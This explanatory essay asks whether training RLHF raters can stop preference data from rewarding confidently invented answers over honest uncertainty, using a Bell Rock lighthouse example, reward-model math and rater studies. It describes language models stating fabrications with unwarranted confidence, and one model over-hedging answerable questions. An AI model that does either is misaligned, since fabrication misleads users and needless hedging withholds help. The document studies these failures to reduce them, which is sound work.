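# Can Training Human Raters Reduce the Reward for Confident Fabrication in Preference Data?

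## How preference labels can reward invented answers

A language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow a prompt. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then adjust it so that its answers suit its users. One of the main methods for this second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Companies pay people, called raters, to compare pairs of answers. The records of these comparisons are called preference data, and developers use them to train the model to give more answers of the kind raters prefer.

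A rater may prefer a confident fabrication (an invented or false answer stated without any sign of doubt) to honest uncertainty (a hedge or an abstention that fits the model's knowledge). If enough raters choose this way, invented answers become more frequent in models trained on their labels. One possible remedy is to train the raters, as employers, examination boards and medical schools have long trained people who judge the work of others. As of late 2026, however, no published trial appears to have measured how training raters against this error affects a model, so much of the case for it rests on inference from neighbouring fields.

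### From a pair of answers to a label

Suppose that a user asks in what year keepers first lit the lighthouse on the Bell Rock, a reef off the east coast of Scotland. The answer is 1811, which few people know. A model might produce any of these replies:

| Type of answer | Wording |
|---|---|
| Correct and plain | "1811." |
| Correct but hedged | "I think it was 1811, though I am not certain." |
| False but hedged | "It may have been 1822, but I am not certain." |
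| False and confident | "Keepers first lit the lamp on 14 October 1822, after winter storms had twice delayed the work." |
| Abstention | "I don't know the year. The Northern Lighthouse Board should have a record of it." |

A rater usually sees the question with two of these answers and marks the better one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that developers commonly reduce even an eight-point scale to a binary signal before training. This leaves a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, with no record of how strongly the rater preferred the chosen one. The rater's reason was usually never recorded at all.

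A rater only has to prefer the chosen answer to the other one, and as Lambert points out, every answer on offer may be wrong. A rater who compares the two versions of the 1822 answer can only reward one way of being wrong over another.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes an influential version of the process. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and, to collect comparisons faster, had them rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a rater who ranked all five Bell Rock answers would produce ten pairs. If that rater ranked the false, confident answer first, that one mistake would add four pairs to the data in which the fabrication wins.

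### From labels to a model's behaviour

Developers cannot ask a person to judge every answer a model produces during training, so they use the labels to train a second model, called a reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number meant to be higher for answers that raters would favour.

The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that accompanies his textbook, derives it in a few steps. Give each answer a positive strength p, and assume that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is A's share of the total, pA/(pA + pB). Write each strength as exp(r), so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rA) then gives:

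P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and the predicted share of raters who prefer A approaches 100 per cent as A's score rises further above the other answer's. Training adjusts the reward model until the score differences fit the raters' choices. The penalty for each pair is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is large when the rejected answer has the higher score and close to zero when the chosen answer's score is much higher.

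Suppose that raters prefer the confident 1822 answer to the abstention 70 per cent of the time. The score difference that best fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85 in favour of the fabrication. At 60 per cent the difference is about 0.41, and at 50 per cent it is zero. The calculation uses only the raters' choices, not whether the answer is true. If raters favour one kind of answer across many questions, the reward model can fit their choices by giving higher scores to whatever those answers have in common, such as an exact date or an assured tone. It will then score answers with those features higher on questions that no rater has seen.

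Even sound labels can contribute to rewarding invented answers. When a model has solid grounds for a date, raters have good reason to prefer a plain "1811" to a hedged one. But a reward model that cannot distinguish true dates from false ones may learn from such pairs only to score confident answers higher.

In the last step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Developers subtract from the score a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting too far from the starting model. If training reached the exact optimum, the odds of the model giving answer A rather than answer B would equal the starting odds multiplied by exp((rA − rB)/β). With β at 0.5, the 70 per cent preference would multiply the odds of the fabrication by about 5. With β at 0.1, it would multiply them by about 4,800, and a 60 per cent preference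 would multiply them by about 58. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so these figures are only illustrative. They indicate that a modest majority among raters can become a strong tendency in a model, and that partly correcting the raters could be worthwhile.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labeled pairs, most often with direct preference optimization. The labels still determine which answers training reinforces.

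### What human comparisons still do

Raters now supply only part of the reward. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer automatically. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that used only such checks, because every prompt in the data had one. For other tasks, developers can have an AI system compare the answers. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates that one human preference costs between one and ten dollars or more, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. He says that AI feedback has become the default, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

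Company documents support this for at least one laboratory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, as well as synthetic data from other models. The balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is not public.

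Human judgments can also influence rewards indirectly. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle personal information, used people's comparisons to train an AI judge, which then scored new answers by itself. If raters shared a preference for confident inventions, a judge trained this way could reproduce that preference across far more answers than any group of raters could score.

Automatic checks do not remove the problem either. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that being able to verify an outcome does not determine what to reward or by how much. Software with an answer key could mark 1811 as right and 1822 as wrong, but someone would still have to decide how much to reward "I don't know".

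Confident fabrication has not disappeared. Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. These cases do not by themselves show that raters are the cause, since other stages of training can produce the same behaviour.

### Why a rater might choose the fabrication

A rater may prefer the confident 1822 answer to the abstention for any of several reasons, and the label is the same in each case. Rater training can address some of these reasons much more easily than others.

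The simplest possibility is that the rater does not recognise the answer as false. It gives a day, a month and a description of bad weather, and most people do not know the true date. A rater who believes the answer has good reason to choose it, because a correct date is more useful than an admission of ignorance. Training could help by teaching raters to treat unsupported detail as a reason to check, and by showing them how to check. But training cannot supply the true date, so a rater with no search tool, or no time to use one, will still judge largely by how the answer is written. Training might also merely make raters suspicious of confidence in general, in which case they would also mark down the plain, correct answer "1811".

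Other raters may know or suspect that the date is wrong and still prefer the answer because it is fluent and complete and it addresses the question. To make a single choice, they must weigh such qualities against one another. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things that a reward model compresses into one number. Raters may also disagree about what the words in their instructions mean. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Training looks most promising in these cases, where the rater already has the relevant fact and lacks only the intended standard. A trainer can state that standard, illustrate it and correct raters as they practise applying it.

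Finally, working conditions may lead a rater to prefer the fabrication. The InstructGPT researchers gave priority to helpfulness when they collected training data, although they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A conscientious rater told to prioritize helpfulness could well rank an abstention below a fabricated answer. Ghafouri and colleagues note that time pressure encourages snap judgments. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, lists time pressure, low wages, unclear evaluation metrics and unpaid training time among their working conditions. Training can do little about any of this. A rater who knows the standard and how to check a date still has a reason not to check it if every extra minute loses them money. The remedy in that case is to change the instructions,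 the pay or the time allowed.

These reasons can operate together. Asking raters about truth as well as preference can help separate them. The InstructGPT raters also marked, yes or no, whether an answer contained a hallucination, the usual term for made-up content. A rater who marks the 1822 answer as made up but still prefers it has not been deceived by it.

Researchers on the same project had instructed raters to reward "epistemic humility", and the resulting model sometimes hedged on questions that had a fairly clear answer. Asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, although the researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspected that raters had favoured hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this preference. Their interpretation rested on selected examples, not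 a controlled comparison, but it fits the mechanism described above, which will amplify a preference for hedging as readily as a preference for invention.

### Accuracy, agreement and halo

Judging whether training has improved raters requires something to compare them with. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) identifies two common options. Developers can test raters against "gold-standard" labels that the developers supply, or measure how well raters agree with one another.

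Raters can agree with each other without being accurate. In research on rating, the *true score* is the rating that experts agree an item deserves, *accuracy* is how close a rater comes to that score, and *agreement* is how close raters are to each other. If the abstention has the higher true score but all ten raters choose the confident 1822 answer, they have perfect agreement and zero accuracy.

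Published figures often measure only how much raters agree. Raters who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, while a separate group, hired without a screening test, reached about 77 per cent. We cannot tell from these figures which group was right more often. Most comparisons also had only one labeller because of cost, so agreement on them could not be measured.

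Taking a majority vote among more raters can cancel out random errors that differ from person to person, but not a mistake that most raters share. Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human preference data are noisy but low in bias, whereas AI-generated preferences are the reverse. A common weakness for confident answers would be a serious exception to that rule, because it would look like consensus. Consistent ratings over time would not rule out the problem either. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that a person who reads "helpful" as "informative" may give very stable ratings of the wrong quality.

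Such shared mistakes can arise from *halo*, in which one impression of an item affects the ratings of its other qualities. The exact date and the winter storms make the 1822 answer seem well researched, so a rater may give it a high mark for truthfulness without checking anything. A rater affected by halo believes the answer is accurate and is not knowingly trading truth for fluency.

An answer's true score depends on judgements as well as facts. The year was 1811, which raters can check. But before the people running a labelling programme can call any rater accurate, they must also decide whether "I don't know" should rank above a hedged 1822, and how much a needless hedge should count against a correct answer.

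## Deciding which answers raters should prefer

Nearly everyone would agree that a plain "1811" is the best of the five Bell Rock answers and that the invented account of October 1822 is the worst. The other three are harder to rank, and their order depends partly on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Ranking the five answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, proposed an order for four of the five types, which they used to test whether reward models unfairly penalise expressions of doubt. If C stands for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one, U for an expression of uncertainty and r for the score, their order is:

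r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

A plain "1811" therefore comes first, followed by the hedged 1811, the hedged 1822 and the confident 1822. This ranking determines the preferred answer in all six possible pairs. So "I think it was 1811, though I am not certain" ranks above the confident 1822, however well researched that answer looks.

The order also permits ties. A reward model could give both versions of 1822 the same score and still satisfy it, but a rater who must pick one needs a strict ranking. Fein and colleagues intended the order for a reward model "with capability on a task", meaning one that can usually tell right answers from wrong ones. Raters need the same ability, because someone who cannot tell whether 1811 or 1822 is correct cannot apply the order, even after memorising it.

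Fein and colleagues gave abstention no place. OpenAI had already suggested one in May 2024, in the first edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. That edition ranked no answer below a hedged right answer and above a hedged wrong one. Combining the two gives a complete standard for the running example:

| Rank | Answer | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
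| 1 | "1811." | Has the date and no needless doubt |
| 2 | "I think it was 1811, though I am not certain." | Has the date, but may spend time checking it |
| 3 | "I don't know the year. The Northern Lighthouse Board should have a record of it." | Has no date, but knows where to look |
| 4 | "It may have been 1822, but I am not certain." | Has a wrong date and a warning |
| 5 | "Keepers first lit the lamp on 14 October 1822…" | Has a wrong date and no reason to doubt it |

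The order of ranks 3 and 4 is the least certain. A guess of 1822 is only eleven years out, and it would tell someone who knew nothing about the lighthouse that the building dates from the early nineteenth century. A hedged guess at the dose of a medicine has no such merit. The abstention also ranks where it does partly because it mentions the Northern Lighthouse Board, and a bare "I don't know" would help the user less. Trainers could reasonably teach this part of the ranking as a default and show raters some exceptions.

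Another difficulty is that the ranking depends on whether an answer is true, not on whether its wording fits the model's knowledge, as honesty requires. A model might output "1811" with almost no grounds for it and happen to be right. The ranking puts this lucky guess first because it reads the same as an answer based on knowledge.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

A rule for guessing must account for wrong answers as well as right ones. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed such a rule for the tests that developers use to compare models. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model could only gain by guessing. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but they thought its scoring guide might rate "I don't know" lower than a "fair" answer with invented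 content.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, alongside the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the expected value of giving it is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The result is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model gains by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. With t at 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, although its formula gives 3.) Suppose that a model has a 60 per cent chance of being right about the Bell Rock. Its answer is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 90 per cent the answer is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, and it should speak up. Other thresholds give different advice:

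| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Value of a guess with a 60% chance | Value of a guess with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

Examiners have long penalized wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, where candidates knew the penalty and could decide when to guess.

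No single threshold suits every question. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. They also call OpenAI's ranking of correct answer, no answer and wrong answer vague, because it does not specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Raters given no threshold will each supply their own. A rater who would accept even odds and one who wants near certainty could label the same pair differently, even if both are careful.

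An equivalent version of the rule may be easier to teach. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error, so at a threshold of 0.75, "I don't know" earns 0.75 points. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiments because they thought its incentives were easier to understand.

Neither version covers hedged answers, a gap that the researchers acknowledge. To fill it, a programme might keep the plain Bell Rock answers at +1 and −3 and the abstention at 0, but score a hedged correct answer at, to use made-up values, +0.8 and a hedged false one at −1. A model would then do best to abstain when its chance of being right is below about 56 per cent, to hedge between 56 and 91 per cent, and to answer plainly above that. Many other values would also fit the ranking of the five answers but would move these boundaries, so the ranking alone does not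 determine when a model should hedge.

### What a single preference label leaves out

To apply the threshold rule, a rater would need to know how likely the model was to be right. The text of an answer does not contain that information, and its tone is a poor guide to it. When Kalai and colleagues asked four leading models 4,326 factual questions and stated the penalty each time, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had never answered.

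Even a rater who checks every fact can produce labels that conflict with the rule. Suppose a model answers 100 obscure questions about lighthouses and gets 60 right. A rater compares each answer with an abstention, looks up the truth, and correctly prefers the answer 60 times and the abstention 40 times. If the reward model cannot distinguish the correct answers from the incorrect ones, the best-fitting score difference is about 0.41 in favour of answering, as for any 60 per cent preference. Under the rule with t at 0.75, the 100 answers score 60 − 40 × 3 = −60 points, so abstaining throughout would have been better. In this situation, accurate labels favour guessing whenever the model is right more than half the time, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5.

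A developer could tell the rater about the 60 per cent success rate, perhaps after measuring the model on similar questions. The rater could then follow the rule by choosing the abstention in all 100 pairs, including the 60 in which the answer was correct. But those 60 choices would contradict the ranking, and they would teach a more capable reward model that giving a correct date is worse than abstaining.

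It seems better for raters to record what they can establish, such as whether the answer is true, false or an abstention, and for the developer to apply the penalty afterwards. In the lighthouse example, tripling the weight of each comparison that an answer loses to an abstention would change 60 wins against 40 losses to 60 against 120. The best-fitting difference would then favour abstaining by about 0.69, as the threshold of 0.75 requires.

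Where software can check the answer, developers can put the numbers directly into the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. However, exact penalties do not guarantee success. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) finds that when an earlier method used the same scoring rule with varying thresholds, the size of the reward gave models little direct indication of which threshold applied. The paper's own method also controls how the threshold varies during training.

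### Building true scores

A ranking can be used in training only after someone has applied it to particular answers. In research on performance ratings, experts usually do this. They study each item under better conditions than ordinary raters have, often watching a recorded performance more than once. They first rate it alone, so that a confident or senior colleague cannot sway the others. The researchers then average the ratings or ask the experts to discuss their differences and reach a consensus.

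For the Bell Rock answers, the experts would first confirm the date from a reliable record, and each would then rank the five answers under the written standard. Suppose four of five experts put the abstention above the hedged 1822, and the fifth objects that a near miss is more useful than nothing. In discussion, they might find that the fifth had overlooked the standard, in which case the consensus corrects a mistake. They might also find that they reasonably disagree about what users need. Forcing agreement would then hide the disagreement, and the programme would do better to leave that pair out of its tests or make the standard more specific.

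In "Meaning and Measurement of Performance Rating Accuracy" (1988), the organizational psychologists Sulsky and Balzer questioned whether experts' ratings should be called true scores, since experts can share a bias just as ordinary raters can. They also objected that researchers had used "accuracy" for several different measures, which may lead to different conclusions.

The objection to expert agreement has much more force against how the experts ranked abstentions and hedges in the Bell Rock example than against the factual part of their ranking. The date of 1811 rests on records, but no record can show that the experts ranked an abstention or a hedge wrongly. A programme can reduce the problem by keeping the two kinds of judgement separate, so that nobody mistakes a policy about hedging for a fact.

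A rater who marks every answer two points too low on a ten-point scale gives inaccurate scores but may still put the answers in the right order. Preference data record only the order, so raters' accuracy should be measured as the share of test pairs in which they pick the answer with the higher true score.

The InstructGPT team used its own judgements as the standard. According to Coyne, the researchers tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. This selected people who judged as the researchers did, but whether it also selected people who were good at spotting invented facts depends on how well the researchers had checked the answers.

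### What published instructions tell raters

The instructions for InstructGPT date from 2022 but are still among the most detailed that a leading developer has published. In the final evaluations, raters were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first unless one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. A rater could easily use this exception to defend the 1822 answer, because the stakes are low, an exact date looks far more helpful than "I don't know", and one wrong year may seem a slight untruth. An instruction meant to discourage confident fabrication would have to state that an invented central fact is never a slight untruth.

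Other developers gave raters different amounts of guidance that year. Anthropic's researchers wrote of helpfulness and harmlessness that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit" (quoted in Coyne). DeepMind's researchers asked raters whether an answer had broken specific rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice. A rule against stating unsupported details as fact would fit DeepMind's format well. It would give raters something definite to look for, unlike a general request for honesty.

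The manuals that leading laboratories give their raters are largely private. The closest public equivalent is OpenAI's Model Spec, released on 29 October 2026 and announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec is not a rater manual, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that it is written mainly for people and that the company uses it to guide training and evaluation, so a rater's instructions ought at least to be consistent with it.

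The new version groups its guidance under five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This rules out the confident 1822 answer but is less helpful for choosing between an abstention and a hedged guess.

In an earlier version of this guidance, OpenAI (2025) asked models to be forthright about their knowledge and confidence. It also advised them to usually attempt ambiguous requests and mention what further information would help. This second piece of advice concerns doubt about what the user wants, and a rater who misapplied it to doubt about facts would start rewarding guesses.

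Examples can prevent such misreadings if they are hard enough. OpenAI says its examples often lie near an important decision boundary, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complained that many of the new ones have obvious answers and do not teach what to do in difficult cases. Rater training could fail in the same way. Almost anyone who knows the date will choose "1811" over the October 1822 story, so that pair teaches little. Raters would have to apply the standard to choose between an abstention and a hedged "1822".

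### Whether training overwrites people's preferences

All of this assumes a developer is entitled to tell raters what to prefer. If the labels are meant to record what people want from a language model, teaching raters a ranking replaces what the developer set out to measure. Someone at a pub quiz may sincerely prefer a bold guess to "I don't know", but after training, their labels would no longer show that preference.

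Coyne's answer depends on which of three purposes the labels serve. Raters may *extend* the developer's own judgement to cases that the developer has no time to decide. They may provide *evidence*, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have *authority*, as representatives of the public, to decide how a model should behave. Training is plainly proper for raters who extend the developer's judgement, because they have to learn what that judgement is. Coyne argues that it is not proper for raters who have authority, because calibrating them with worked examples, or overruling them when they deviate, suppresses the independence on which their authority rests.

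Coyne places factual accuracy under evidence, and gives the correctness of a medicine dose as an example. This supports teaching raters how to check a claim, but not teaching them to repeat the developer's beliefs, because he sees no reason to think that developers know such facts better than raters do. He thinks the two purposes are compatible if the developer wants raters' judgments to match the facts. The developer should then choose raters for their ability to judge accurately, and a true score for the Bell Rock question should come from the historical record.

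Ghafouri and colleagues also weaken the objection by questioning whether raters always have a preference to overwrite. They argue that people have no meaningful preference about routine factual answers, and that they often form a judgement on the spot from whatever catches their attention. In one dataset, the same person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to identical material, and classified 25 as showing no real opinion and 14 as showing an opinion formed in the moment. They had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the figures do not measure how common the problem is among ratings in general.

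If a rater prefers the 1822 answer only because the winter storms caught their attention, little is lost when training removes that preference. This argument does not apply to the quiz player, who may have a stable and considered preference for guesses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some preferences are genuine, and suggest looking for those that stay the same over time and under different wordings. These checks would have to be done before training. Afterwards, raters may answer consistently because they have learned the standard, so their consistency would not be evidence of what they originally preferred.

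Coyne recommends collecting different kinds of judgement separately. Here, trained raters would judge whether an answer is true and whether its details have support. A representative group of untrained users could say how they feel about guesses, hedges and abstentions, which could inform the choice of threshold. This would cost more, and Coyne admits that it doesn't settle how much weight to give each set of judgements. A developer might still decide to disregard users' liking for bold guesses on medical questions.

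The developer would decide which answers raters should prefer, and Coyne's account implies that it should say so. He warns that companies can appear to shift responsibility to raters by presenting labels as independent judgements while keeping control of the standard. A company may be right to train its raters to prefer "I don't know" to an invented date, but it should not then describe the result simply as what people prefer.

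## Measuring how often raters reward fabrication

Once a developer has decided which answers are preferable, the main measure of raters' errors is the *fabrication-reward rate*, the share of test pairs in which raters prefer a confident fabrication to honest uncertainty. Raters may choose a fabrication because they don't notice it is false, or they may notice and choose it anyway. Most published studies measure only one of these failures or don't distinguish between them.

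### Factual errors in assertive text

The most detailed early evidence comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo. Their first experiment used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most of them written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowd workers checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as a factual mistake, needless repetition or a refusal to do something reasonable. A separate group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors also lowered it, but by much less.

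An abstention is a kind of refusal, so this result suggests that raters may not reward "I don't know". But the tasks were ones a model could reasonably attempt. A model given an article has no good reason to decline to summarise it, and the workers were probably right to mark down such refusals. The experiment does not show how they would have rated an abstention on a question the model could not answer.

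Refusals are also much easier to spot than factual errors. On an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, workers scored 0.94 for spotting refusals and 0.64 for spotting factual errors. The small penalty for factual errors may therefore mean that people either forgave them or missed them.

The second experiment examined what people miss. Hidden instructions told the models to write cautiously, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. Two further instructions varied how complex the language was. Crowd workers checked 1,500 of the resulting texts for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. They found far more factual errors than the workers did:

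| Style of text | Texts with a factual error, according to crowd workers | Texts with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive texts had the most errors, but the workers reported the fewest in them. Even if every error they reported was real, they caught only about 57 per cent of the errors in cautious text, 21 per cent in normal text and 9 per cent in assertive text. The workers, who earned 60 pence for each pair of texts they checked, had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so telling people to search is evidently not enough.

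Individual workers may have done somewhat better than these percentages suggest, because the researchers combined about four verdicts on each text by majority vote. If four people each independently caught 30 per cent of errors, they would catch only about 22 per cent by majority vote, counting each tie as half a catch.

More assertive texts also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether an assertive tone raised the scores or whether better texts also seemed more assertive. They did find signs of a halo effect. Workers shown an answer written for a different prompt rightly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though the instructions had asked them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers thought that precise instructions, several examples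 and a trained group of raters might partly solve this, but they did not test it.

The experiment's models date from 2023 and were much weaker than those of 2026. The researchers were the only experts, and they described their own ratings as "not strictly" unbiased. If they divided their 300 texts evenly among the five styles, each percentage in the right-hand column is based on about 60 texts, and the figure for assertive text on about 15 errors. They also left refusals out of the main comparison. Because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 per cent, this excluded many of the answers that most resembled an abstention. The researchers say that including refusals did not significantly change their conclusions.

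### Raters penalise hedges more than they reward emphasis

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that a public reward model trained on human feedback scored plain statements higher than both strengthened and weakened ones. Plain statements ("It's Nouakchott") scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") scored 0.82, and weakened ones ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott") scored −1.86. This finding is more specific than the common claim that raters "prefer confidence".

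The reward model gave plain statements the highest average score, whereas a model that had simply learned to favour confidence should have scored the strengthened statements highest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the average scores imply that raters would choose a plain statement over a strengthened one about 96 per cent of the time, and over a weakened one 99.7 per cent of the time.

The researchers then looked for the source of these scores in the datasets used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of the texts raters rejected and 4.47 per cent of those they chose. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95 per cent) than in chosen ones (2.72 per cent). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9 per cent less often than plain ones and 8 per cent less often than emphatic ones. The labels therefore showed a bias against hedges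 but none in favour of emphasis.

This bias is far smaller than one would expect from the scores. The two measurements are hard to compare because the researchers tested the reward model on short answers about capital cities, while the labels covered longer and more varied texts. Later studies of other reward models, including one by Fein and colleagues, also found a bias against expressed uncertainty.

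Emphasis may add little because a plain statement already sounds certain. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI system's answer to a difficult question or look it up. The participants chose to rely on plain and emphatic answers nearly 90 per cent of the time, but when an answer began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90 per cent of the time.

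Teaching raters to distrust phrases like "I'm certain" would thus target something they already mark down a little. The invented account of October 1822 contains no such phrase, and neither do most false answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3 per cent of models' wrong answers carried no hedge, but only 2.1 per cent were openly assertive. Raters need to learn to question plain statements and to stop penalising hedges that the evidence justifies. Zhou and colleagues suggested training raters to be aware of a bias against uncertainty.

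However, some of the apparent bias against hedged answers may be good judgement. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 per cent, so a rater who often rejects hedged answers might be rejecting errors. The labels that Zhou and colleagues examined cannot show whether raters were responding to the hedges or the errors, because the chosen and rejected texts differed in content as well as wording. A fair test needs two answers that make the same claim, such as "1811" and "I think it was 1811, though I am not certain".

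The effect of a hedge also varies with language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual speakers the same kind of task in English and in French, German or Japanese. Participants said they would rely on emphatic answers 79 per cent of the time in Japanese and 55 per cent in French. They were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Relying on an answer is different from preferring it, but a company that employs raters in several languages should not assume that a result in one language applies to the others.

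AI judges can have the opposite bias. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset in which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, had rated answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. A developer who combines human and AI labels may be mixing opposite errors and should not use an AI judge's preferences as the answer key for its raters.

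### Preferring an answer known to be false

Hosking's crowd workers had to find the errors themselves. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) largely removed that difficulty in *Fool Me, Fool Me*. They showed 71 people pairs of ChatGPT answers about recent events and told them that one answer in each pair admitted a possible lack of knowledge while the other gave false information. The participants preferred the false answer in 247 of 355 choices (69.6 per cent).

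In a second version, 80 other people made the same kind of choice and then had to say whether a sentence in their preferred answer was true. If they were wrong, they had to wait 30 seconds. They still preferred the false answer 68.25 per cent of the time. Most seem to have understood what they had chosen, since those who picked the false answer judged the sentence correctly in 85 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

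These results suggest that many people knowingly prefer a fabrication to an admission of ignorance, but the results are hard to interpret. Participants in the second version gave an average of only 1.25 out of 5 when asked whether ChatGPT should provide information even if it is incorrect. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare these participants to people who believe in healthy eating but choose junk food. Some participants may have clicked on the fuller answer without thinking about the warning. The statistical tests also treated each person's five choices as if five different people had made them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

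More importantly, the researchers asked people which answer they preferred, not which was better under a stated standard. Paid raters told to put truth first might choose very differently. If they still choose the same way, they are good candidates for training in that standard.

A larger study with newer models found a similar order of preference. For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues recruited 599 people in the United States to rate answers generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw 18 questions, each with a correct answer, a false answer or a refusal. They were most satisfied with correct answers, less with false ones, and least with refusals. Bare refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5.

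Participants also rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so Nahar and colleagues argue that a failure to tell them apart cannot fully explain the preference. That is fair, but the difference was only about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Because the average for all answers was 3.5, a typical false answer still scored around 3. Many participants probably doubted the false answers without recognising them as false, so these ratings reflect both poor detection and a dislike of refusals.

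The refusals were also about as unhelpful as possible. When the model gave a brief reason, such as a lack of relevant information, satisfaction rose from 1.23 to 1.91 among people who saw two refusals in 18 questions. Among those who saw four, it rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of refusals made on safety grounds, found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial help drew the least negative. An abstention that refers the user to the Northern Lighthouse Board might do better than a bare "I don't know", so a test that used only bare ones could exaggerate raters' dislike of honest uncertainty.

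### Building a test set

A developer can measure its own raters with a set of *keyed items*, practice or test items for which experts have already established the true score. The set needs two kinds of pair and a separate question about truth:

| Measure | What the rater sees | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication-reward rate | The confident 1822 answer and an abstention or a hedged answer | Preferring the confident 1822 answer |
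| Needless-hedge rate | A correct, well-supported "1811" and an abstention or a hedged answer | Preferring the abstention or the hedge |
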